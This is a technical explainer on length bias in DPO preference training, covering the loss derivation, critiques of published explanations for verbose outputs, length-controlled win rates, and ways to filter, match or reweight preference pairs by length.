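# Reducing length bias in DPO by balancing preference data, down-sampling tokens and down-weighting excess tokens

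## How DPO works and where length enters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to generate text during training.

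Models trained with DPO often write longer answers than the ones they learned from, and the longer answers are not necessarily better. Examining the DPO formula shows where length enters.

### Preference pairs, the reference model and β

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real datasets hold tens of thousands of pairs, with responses of dozens or hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words).

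Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. A frozen copy of that starting model, the reference model, stays fixed while the other copy changes. Its role comes from RLHF, where the aim is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from the reference model's. For any reward r, the best model under that aim has a known form:

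$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a sum over all possible responses, which is too expensive to estimate well. Solving for r gives β log(π\*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the two models' probabilities:

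$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The subscripts c and r stand for chosen and rejected, π_θ is the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the two terms in Δ is the implicit reward of one response, and Δ is the margin. The loss is averaged over all pairs and falls as the margin grows. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference; Hugging Face's default is 0.1.

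### The margin as a sum over tokens

A language model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the margin out in this way:

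$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \ell_t^{\,c} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \ell_t^{\,r}, \qquad \ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The token log-ratio ℓ is positive when the trained model gives a token more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. T_c and T_r are the token counts of the chosen and rejected responses, and the formula does not divide by either.

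In an example pair, A, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Each chosen token has a log-ratio of 0.05, each rejected token has a log-ratio of 0.02, and β is 0.1. Pair B has the same log-ratios, but its chosen response has 100 tokens and its rejected one has 200. Real log-ratios vary a great deal from token to token, but constant ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.

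| | Chosen sum | Rejected sum | Margin Δ | σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, chosen longer | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Pair B, chosen shorter | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

Per token, the trained model favours the chosen response equally in both pairs. If both responses in pair A had been 100 tokens long, the margin would have been 0.3, so the extra 100 tokens account for 0.5 of the 0.8 margin. Lu and colleagues call the reward overestimated in cases like A and underestimated in cases like B.

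That description assumes positive log-ratios. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by lowering the probability of the rejected response, not by raising that of the chosen one, and log-ratios can be negative for both. If every chosen token has a log-ratio of −0.02 and every rejected token −0.05, the margins swap, to 0.1 for pair A and 0.8 for pair B. In either case, the longer response carries more weight in the margin than its per-token values alone would give it, but whether that increases or decreases the margin depends on the sign of the log-ratios.

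### What one training step changes

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the minus sign at the front means each update follows the direction of the bracket, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) sets how much a pair contributes to the update. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair badly wrong, 0.5 when they tie, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin, so pairs the model has already learned have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The β in front scales the whole update, and β also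 appears inside Δ.

Length affects this expression in two ways. First, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a 200-token response contributes 200 terms to the bracket and a 100-token response contributes 100. Second, the margin Δ depends on length, so the weight σ(−Δ) does too. At the first training step, length affects only the number of terms, because the trained model and the reference model are identical, which makes every log-ratio zero and gives every pair a weight of 0.5.

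Later the two effects can oppose each other. In the table, pair A has the smaller weight, but its chosen response has twice as many tokens. Multiplying weight by token count gives 0.31 × 200 = 62 for pair A and 0.48 × 100 = 48 for the other pair. This is a crude count, because it ignores how token gradients differ and partly cancel. Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the update. The number of terms supports their argument, but σ(−Δ) reduces the contribution of those pairs. Researchers disagree about how much this arithmetic causes long answers and how much the labels do.

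### How much longer the answers become

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on two human-labelled datasets, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The team trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts.

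The DPO models' answers were on average longer than both the chosen and the rejected responses, about twice as long according to the paper's summary. They were longer at smaller β, which is consistent with β's role in keeping the model near its starting point. Much of the growth came early in training. On the dialogues, at β = 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked within that first tenth, while length kept rising.

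One published sample illustrates the words DPO can add. A user planning a move asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The starting model answers "No." The DPO model answers with a long paragraph that begins "Well yes and no" and ends on plastic packaging and the environment. Park and colleagues picked their samples to show a third model winning, so this example is not a typical case.

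They also tested how well length predicts the implicit reward. The correlation was weak or absent on the dataset's responses, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variance on answers that the trained models had generated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this regression to several model sizes and found that length explained more of the reward in weaker models and in models held closer to the reference. This is consistent with the longer answers at small β, because the regression measures how well length predicts the implicit reward, not how many tokens the model writes.

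DPO does not always double response length. In the same paper's appendix, Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, went from 252 to only 276 tokens after DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-made labels. More recent measurements fall between these extremes. In *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), training on MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 human annotators, raised mean length from 289 to 385 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which covers a self-hosted corporate model, reports that length rose from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens in the first DPO runs, a 49% increase that the paper describes as nearly a doubling.

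DPO can also shorten answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen responses followed a short template and the rejected ones were long, and plain DPO shortened the model's answers from 28 words to 15. So a developer who sees lengths drift should first check the length gap in the data, which can be far larger than the few tokens in Park and colleagues' datasets. In two parts of the preference data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, about a fifth of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones by at least 538 and 564 tokens respectively.

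### Three places to intervene

A developer can change which pairs enter the average, how much each token counts within the sums, or the formula around the sums.

Balancing the data means filtering, reweighting or adding preference pairs until length no longer predicts which response was chosen, without changing the loss. Token methods use the same data but change how the loss counts tokens. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, computes the margin on equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from both responses. LD-DPO gives less weight to the longer response's tokens beyond the length of the shorter one. Hugging Face's trainer supports LD-DPO through the `ld_alpha` setting.

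Changes to the objective include R-DPO, which adds a term proportional to the length gap, and length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's summed log-ratio by its token count. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses the normalized form because a summed margin grows with the number of tokens. Its β is 5, fifty times Hugging Face's default for the summed loss, because averaging makes the log-ratios smaller. In the example, pair A's averages differ by 0.03, which gives a margin of 0.003 at β = 0.1 and 0.15 at β = 5, so a β tuned for one form is unsuitable for the other.

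The distinction between token methods and objective methods is partly a convention, since dividing by the token count is the same as weighting every token by one over the length. In practice, they differ in what the training code needs. R-DPO and length normalization need only each response's total log-ratio and its length, while SamPO and LD-DPO need the log-ratios of individual tokens, or at least of separate stretches of tokens. Computing the reference model's values once before training saves memory, as in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), but storing only the total for each response is enough for plain DPO and not for the token methods.

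Truncation also changes the lengths before any of these methods acts. Hugging Face's trainer cuts sequences at 1,024 tokens by default, so the length gap between chosen and rejected responses can be smaller in the loss than in the data file.

### The length-controlled win rate

Making answers shorter is easier than telling whether they are as good. Many comparisons rely on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and an AI judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. However, judges tend to favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for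 as much detail as possible.

Their correction, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\text{model} + \varphi \cdot \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{length difference}}{s}\Big) + \text{instruction}\Big)$$

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s and passed through tanh, which flattens large differences, so a tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length on the verdicts, separately for each model. The LC win rate is the average win probability across all instructions, recomputed with the length term set to zero. It estimates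 how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 0.6, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.46, the raw win rate is 61%, and the LC win rate is 50%.

On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. The win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose outputs were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (bootstrap p = 0.07).

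The LC win rate can give too much credit to very short answers, which matters when evaluating remedies for length bias. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The LC win rate also doesn't show how long the answers were, so it should be reported with the mean token count.

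LC win rates from different papers often cannot be compared directly. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which used GPT-4o as judge, notes that the correlation of 0.98 holds only for the default judge and baseline. It also notes that the standard error AlpacaEval prints for the LC win rate covers error from fitting the regression but not from sampling instructions. That standard error was at most 0.26 points in the paper's runs, while the one for the raw win rate reached 1.9 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the length-controlled ranking of some models depended on the judge and the adjustment method. A one-point LC lead for one length remedy over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

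## Finding out whether the data or the loss is causing the length bias

When a DPO model starts to write longer answers, it may be learning a preference for long responses from the labels. Or the loss may be giving long responses extra influence, in which case balancing the labels would not stop the growth. Knowing the cause helps to decide whether to change the preference pairs or the loss.

### Measuring the length gap

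The first step is to plot a histogram of the length gap, which is the chosen response's token count minus the rejected response's. Tokens should be counted after truncation, using the tokenizer of the model being trained. The mean gap can be misleading. If nine pairs have a gap of +10 tokens and a tenth has a gap of −90, the mean is zero even though the longer response was chosen in nine of the ten pairs.

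The developer should also count how often the chosen response is the longer one, leaving out ties. If the share is near 50%, knowing which response is longer barely helps predict the label. It is useful to repeat the count for separate ranges of length difference, such as under 20 tokens, 20 to 100, and over 100, because the share should rise with the difference if annotators prefer longer responses.

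UltraFeedback is fairly balanced by length. Lu and colleagues drew 27,000 pairs with a shorter chosen response from its 61,000 pairs, so the longer response was chosen at most 56% of the time. Yet in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained six models on UltraFeedback with plain DPO, and all six models' answers on AlpacaEval became 8 to 41% longer.

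A high share would not prove that the labels are wrong, since longer responses can be better. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, notes that extra length may add useful information when the goal is a helpful answer, but is probably a spurious cue when the goal is to avoid harm. One check is to score both responses with an independent reward model and repeat the count among pairs with similar scores. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five preference datasets with a reward model and found that it agreed with the label in only 70–80% of pairs in four of them, including UltraFeedback. Reward models can favour length too, so a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. Reading a few dozen of the disputed pairs is slower but more reliable.

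### How a small bias in the labels could grow

The usual explanation for verbosity in RLHF is that annotators prefer longer responses. That preference could also explain verbosity in DPO, because the mathematics of DPO allows a small bias in the labels to have a large effect. The datasets of Park and colleagues therefore don't rule this out, even though the answers grew far more than the small length gap in the labels would suggest.

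If annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer one a reward advantage of log(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. The ideal DPO model scales probabilities by exp(r/β), so at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by exp(2.4), or about 11. At β = 0.5 the factor is only 1.6. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that models trained at smaller β wrote longer answers.

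The factor of 11 describes an ideal optimum, which real training may never approach. The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that the loss causes length bias on its own. If annotators picked the longer of two equally good responses half the time, the reward difference would be zero and the ideal model would favour neither length, however many tokens the sums contained. Any effect of the sums would have to arise before training reaches the optimum, through limited data, early stopping, or responses unlike those in the training set.

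Park and colleagues found that length predicted the implicit reward mainly on the models' own answers. The labels alone do not easily explain this, because a model that had learned from them to reward length should also do so on the training responses. The researchers concluded that the problem comes from extrapolation, because DPO fits an implicit reward to one set of responses and that reward behaves differently on the text the trained model later writes.

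Part of that correlation would appear even if training taught the model nothing about length. When a model samples its own answers, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token probabilities, which cannot be negative. Longer answers sum more of these terms, so their total implicit reward tends to be higher. The correlation on generated answers is therefore weaker evidence of a learned length preference than it appears.

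### How the sum could favour length

Lu and colleagues accept that labels can be biased but argue that DPO adds a bias of its own, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

Two pairs like A and B, but with smaller log-ratios, make the argument easy to test. In both, β is 0.1, and the mean token log-ratio is 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. In the longer-chosen pair, the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. In the shorter-chosen pair, the lengths are reversed.

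$$\Delta_{200/100} = 0.1\,(200 \times 0.02 - 100 \times 0.01) = 0.3$$

$$\Delta_{100/200} = 0.1\,(100 \times 0.02 - 200 \times 0.01) = 0$$

In the shorter-chosen pair, the rejected response's extra tokens completely cancel the per-token advantage. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO learns too much from long chosen responses and neglects short ones, even when the short ones are better.

One of the argument's two weak points is that the effect on the margin reverses when both log-ratios are negative. In the table, the per-token advantage stays at 0.01 and only the level changes.

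| Mean log-ratio, chosen / rejected | Δ, longer chosen (200/100) | Δ, shorter chosen (100/200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.005 / −0.005 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| −0.01 / −0.02 | 0 | 0.3 |

A short formula covers all three rows. With mean log-ratios $\bar\ell_c$ and $\bar\ell_r$, swapping the two lengths changes the margin by

$$\Delta_{\text{longer chosen}} - \Delta_{\text{shorter chosen}} = \beta\,(T_{\text{long}} - T_{\text{short}})\,(\bar\ell_c + \bar\ell_r)$$

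The sum of the two mean log-ratios determines which kind of pair gets the larger margin. If the chosen response has gained as much probability per token as the rejected one has lost, length has no net effect on the comparison.

The other weak point is the inference that a larger margin produces a larger update to the model, since the gradient weight σ(−Δ) falls as the margin rises. With the positive log-ratios, the weight is 0.43 for the pair whose chosen response is longer and 0.5 for the pair whose chosen response is shorter. If long chosen responses do produce larger updates, it must be because they contribute more token gradients.

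### Counting the token gradients

Multiplying weights by token counts, as for pairs A and B, gives a rough idea of how much the number of terms can explain.

At the first training step, every weight is 0.5. The longer-chosen pair pushes up a 200-token response with a strength of 0.5 × 200 = 100, and the shorter-chosen pair pushes down a 200-token response with the same strength. In a dataset with equally many of both, the pushes on long responses cancel. If the longer response wins 56% of the time, the upward push on long responses per 100 pairs is 56 × 100 = 5,600 and the downward push is 44 × 100 = 4,400, for a net upward push of 1,200. The 100-token responses get a net downward push of 600.

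In this count, summing the log-ratios over tokens does not create a preference for length at the start of training, but it gives the long responses twice the net push of the short ones. Dividing each response's log-ratio by its token count would make the two pushes equal in size. On this view, the loss amplifies a length bias whose direction the labels determine.

Later in training, the weights can create a length preference even when the labels are balanced. With the positive log-ratios, the upward push on the long response is 0.43 × 200 ≈ 85 and the downward push is 0.5 × 200 = 100, a net push against length. With the negative log-ratios, the weights swap, giving 100 up and 85 down. The loss could therefore favour long answers when the pair with the longer chosen response has the smaller margin, which is the opposite of the mechanism Lu and colleagues describe.

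Relying on the count also means assuming that lowering the probability of a long response shortens answers as much as raising it lengthens them. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token. Training on a long chosen response makes the model more likely to continue at nearly every position. Lowering the probability of a long rejected response frees probability at those positions, but most of it may go to other words rather than the end token. Answers could therefore get longer even if training raises and lowers the probability of long responses equally.

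### Tracking margins by length

A developer can check which of these situations applies by logging the margins on a fixed set of held-out pairs during training, separately for pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Averaging over all pairs hides the difference. In the running example, the average is 0.15 in every row of the table if both kinds of pair are equally common.

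For each group, we can measure the mean margin, the mean weight σ(−Δ), and the mean token log-ratio of the chosen and rejected responses. If the per-token advantage $\bar\ell_c - \bar\ell_r$ is similar in both groups but the margins differ, the difference comes from summing over tokens. If the per-token advantage is larger where the chosen response is longer, summing can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned to favour features of longer responses, or the labels in that group may be easier to learn. Splitting each group into bands by length gap makes the pattern clearer, because under the formula the difference should grow in proportion to the gap.

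The reference model has to stay in the calculation. Liu and colleagues plotted log π_θ(y_c) − log π_θ(y_r), without the reference model, for pairs grouped by which response was longer. The difference was mostly below zero when the chosen response was longer, and they took this as a sign of the implicit reward. But a longer text almost always has a lower total probability, even before training, so a plot of raw probabilities mostly shows how long the texts are. If every token had a probability of about 0.5, the longer-chosen pair would have a raw difference of about −69, while its difference in summed log-ratios is +3.

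The log should also include the mean length of the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Margins describe how the model scores text that others wrote, and its own answers can get longer without a clear change in the margins.

### The derivation behind LD-DPO

Liu and colleagues developed LD-DPO, which gives less weight to the longer response's excess tokens, from a different argument about the loss. They treat the probabilities of the whole responses as the variables. Writing X_c = π_θ(y_c | x) and X_r = π_θ(y_r | x), the derivatives of the DPO loss are

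$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_c} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{X_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_r} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{X_r}$$

The DPO loss has one derivative with respect to X_c, the probability of the chosen response, and another with respect to X_r, the probability of the rejected response. The ratio of the first derivative's size to the second's is X_r/X_c, so the less probable response has the larger derivative. This is usually the longer response, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly raises the probability of the chosen response when that response is longer, and mainly lowers the probability of the rejected response when that one is longer. Lowering it does not necessarily make the short chosen response more likely, and they argue that the two cases together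 produce verbosity.

The predicted effect is suspiciously large. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as a 200-token one. The derivative for the long response would be about 10³⁰ times as large as the one for the short response, which would have no noticeable effect on training.

Training does not change X_c and X_r directly, however. It changes the model's parameters θ, so the chain rule requires a second factor, the gradient of each probability with respect to θ. For any probability X, that gradient equals X times the gradient of log X. For the chosen response this gives

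$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_c}\,\nabla_\theta X_c = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{X_c}\; X_c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The factor 1/X_c cancels for the chosen response, and 1/X_r cancels for the rejected one. This leaves the ordinary DPO gradient, in which both responses have a coefficient of the same size, β σ(−Δ), so the enormous ratio came from the choice of variables.

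Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make a related error in a more recent survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. They state that when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected response's log-probability than the chosen response's. These two derivatives are always equal in size. They separately explain long answers by saying that annotators and reward models prefer longer responses and the DPO gradient then encourages them. That explanation does not depend on the incorrect claim about derivatives.

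Liu and colleagues' conclusion is still partly correct. The gradient of log π_θ(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, so a longer response can have a larger gradient. If the token gradients all pointed the same way, the gradient for 200 tokens would be twice as large as for 100. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and it would be about √2, or 1.4, times as large. A factor between 1.4 and 2 is large enough to matter, but it applies equally to long chosen and long rejected responses.

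One of Liu and colleagues' experiments also fits poorly with their explanation. They consider long chosen responses the main cause of verbosity, because suppressing a rejected response may not affect length. If so, down-weighting excess tokens should help mainly on the chosen side. They tested each side separately with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. AlpacaEval answers averaged 393 tokens with plain DPO, 352 when excess tokens were down-weighted only in chosen responses, and 351 when they were down-weighted only in rejected responses. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, the rejected side had the larger effect, reducing length from 323 tokens to 283, compared with 302 for the chosen side.

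One possible reason is the weight σ(−Δ). When both log-ratios are negative, the excess tokens of a long rejected response enlarge the margin. In the bottom row of the table, ignoring these tokens reduces the margin of the shorter-chosen pair from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises its weight from 0.43 to 0.48, which gives the short chosen response more influence. The ablation does not test this explanation, but it shows that long rejected responses affect the length of the answers.

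### Training only on longer or shorter chosen responses

To test their account, Lu and colleagues drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full dataset. They then repeated the three runs with SamPO, which computes the margin on equal numbers of tokens from both responses.

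The average covers five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions that a program can verify), PiQA (physical common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (recognizing true statements). Before preference training, the model averaged 49.69 and scored 37.17 on IFEval.

| Training pairs | Plain DPO, average | SamPO, average | Plain DPO, IFEval | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
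| Longer chosen | 50.99 | 50.75 | 37.89 | 38.01 |
| Shorter chosen | 40.59 | 49.73 | 6.00 | 33.93 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 | 43.76 | 44.12 |

Plain DPO on the shorter-chosen subset damaged the model badly. IFEval accounts for about 61% of the difference from the longer-chosen run, and some of its instructions require long answers, such as more than 400 words. A model that had learned to answer very briefly would fail those. Brevity cannot be the whole explanation, because scores were also 8.2 points lower on TruthfulQA and 4.2 points lower on PiQA than in the longer-chosen run. Both are multiple-choice tests, where the length of a written answer should not matter.

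SamPO prevented most of the damage by changing only the loss, which is good evidence that the way DPO counts tokens contributed to the collapse. The data mattered too, since plain DPO caused no such collapse on the longer-chosen subset. The two subsets differed by 10.4 points with plain DPO and 1.0 with SamPO. However, SamPO did not make the shorter-chosen subset useful, since the resulting average of 49.73 is almost exactly that of the model before preference training.

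Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards, but the gradient suggests a more specific mechanism. A pair with a low margin keeps a high weight, so an underestimated reward gives that pair more influence on training. In the shorter-chosen subset, every rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so the model can lower the loss by making long text less probable in general. The subset has no pairs with longer chosen responses to correct this. The published scores cannot confirm the mechanism, but it would explain why equalizing the token counts helped so much.

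The experiment is much weaker evidence about why ordinary DPO models write long answers. It compares the six models' accuracy but doesn't report their output lengths. Both subsets are also far more one-sided than the full dataset, where pairs of each kind partly offset one another. Lu and colleagues say the longer-chosen subset degraded performance, but its average was only 1.0 point below the full dataset's, with fewer than half as many pairs. Small differences are also unreliable here, since another of their plain DPO runs on the full dataset averaged 52.80, compared with 51.97 in the table. That 0.83-point difference is about as large as SamPO's apparent gain on the full dataset.

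Selecting by length may also have changed the quality of the labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs and a random 25% of the labels are wrong. The longer response would then be chosen in 55% of pairs, close to the upper limit for UltraFeedback. The labels would be wrong in 18% of the pairs where the longer response was chosen and 33% of those where the shorter one was. An error rate of this size is conceivable given the disagreement rate that Djuhera and colleagues found, although they did not measure true errors. Bad labels alone cannot explain the collapse, because SamPO avoided it with the same labels, but they could explain why the model learned so little from the pairs where the shorter response was chosen.

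### Changing the data and the loss separately

LD-DPO shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval answers from 393 to 308 tokens without changing the data, but this doesn't show that the loss caused the length bias. Malladi gives a derivation, which she calls hand-wavy, in which the labels alone cause the bias and a change to the loss alone corrects it. She assumes that an AI annotator's reward equals the response's length times its true quality per token. If two responses have the same quality per token, 0.01, but are 200 and 100 tokens long, their rewards are 2 and 1, and the annotator would pick the longer one 73% of the time. From this assumption, she derives a loss that divides each log-probability by the response's length.

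A more informative test uses four training runs, which combine either the original pairs or a length-balanced selection with either plain DPO or a loss that equalizes token counts. All four should use the same number of pairs, starting model and β, and the developer should compare answer lengths on the same prompts. Repeating the runs with a second random seed shows how much the lengths vary by chance.

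If the answers still grow with balanced data and plain DPO but stop growing when the loss changes, the loss itself contributes to the growth. If balanced data stop the growth under plain DPO, the growth required the imbalance in the labels. Changing the loss on the original data may then also work, because the loss's sum over tokens amplifies any imbalance. If the answers grow in all four runs, the likelier causes are a low β, extrapolation beyond the training responses, or a preference for detailed content that remains after balancing. A variant that needs less compute is to train plain DPO only on pairs whose two responses have nearly the same length, so that neither the length gap nor unequal token counts can explain any growth.

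The result applies to the model and settings that produced it. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with plain DPO at β = 0.1. The average AlpacaEval answer went from 421 to 422 tokens in Lu and colleagues' run, which made three passes through the data, and from 326 to 393 in Liu and colleagues' run, which made one. The teams also used different learning rates and batch sizes. They probably generated the answers differently too, because their starting lengths differ even though the starting model was the same.

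## Filtering and balancing preference pairs by length

When the labels favour long responses, a developer can change the preference pairs instead of the loss. This requires no new training code, and the developer can measure the effect on the data before training. A simple measure is how often someone could guess the preferred response from the two token counts alone. In length-balanced data, they would be right half the time.

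In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the longer response won 650 times. Large gaps predict the label better than small ones:

| Gap in tokens, either direction | Pairs | Longer won | Shorter won | Share won by longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 400 | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| 101–300 | 350 | 235 | 115 | 67% |
| Over 300 | 250 | 195 | 55 | 78% |

Someone who always guesses the longer response gets 65% of these labels right.

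### Capping the gap

The quickest remedy is to cap the length gap by dropping every pair whose responses differ in length by more than a fixed number of tokens. A cap of 100 tokens keeps 400 of the example's pairs. The longer response won 220 of them, so always picking the longer response is now right 55% of the time.

The cap removes the pairs in which length was most informative, but it does not correct the imbalance among the pairs it keeps. It also discards 60% of the data here, including 170 pairs in which the shorter response won.

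Keeping those 170 pairs and dropping only the pairs whose chosen response is more than 100 tokens longer would make length a better predictor of the label than it was in the unfiltered data, mostly in the opposite direction. This filter leaves 570 pairs, and the shorter response won in every pair with a gap over 100 tokens. Guessing "longer" for gaps up to 100 tokens and "shorter" for larger gaps would be right in 390 of the 570 pairs, or 68%. Plain DPO badly damaged the model that Lu and colleagues trained only on pairs whose chosen response was shorter, so a one-sided cap is risky.

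### Matching the two kinds of pair

Matching keeps equal numbers of longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs. The crude version randomly drops 300 of the 650 longer-chosen pairs, which leaves 350 of each kind. This balances the data overall, but not within each length-gap band. The smallest band still has about 118 longer-chosen pairs and 180 shorter-chosen ones, and the largest has 105 and 55. Guessing "shorter" in the smallest band and "longer" in the rest would still get 59% of the labels right. A language model could learn a similar rule, such as that very long answers are good.

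The better version matches within each band of gap size:

1. Sort the pairs into bands by absolute length gap.
2. In each band, count the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs.
3. Keep all pairs of the rarer kind and a random sample of equal size from the other kind.

This keeps 360, 230 and 110 pairs in the three bands. Matching by band discards no more data than the crude version, which also kept 700 pairs, because the longer response won more often in every band. If the shorter response had won more often in one band, the total would have been lower. Length can still help predict the chosen response within a wide band. In the band over 300 tokens, for example, the gaps may be larger in pairs where the longer response won than in pairs where the shorter one did. Narrower bands reduce this problem, as long as each holds enough pairs of both kinds.

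### Reweighting instead of discarding

A developer who doesn't want to discard pairs can weight them instead. In each band, a pair's weight is half the number of pairs in the band divided by the number of pairs of the same kind, longer-chosen or shorter-chosen. The band of gaps over 300 tokens has 250 pairs, so each of the 195 longer-chosen pairs gets a weight of 125/195 = 0.64 and each of the 55 shorter-chosen pairs gets 125/55 = 2.27. Each kind then has a total weight of 125.

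The trainer multiplies each pair's loss by the pair's weight before averaging. Multiplying β by the weight instead would have a different effect, because β also appears inside the margin. If the training code doesn't accept weights, the developer can sample pairs with probabilities proportional to their weights.

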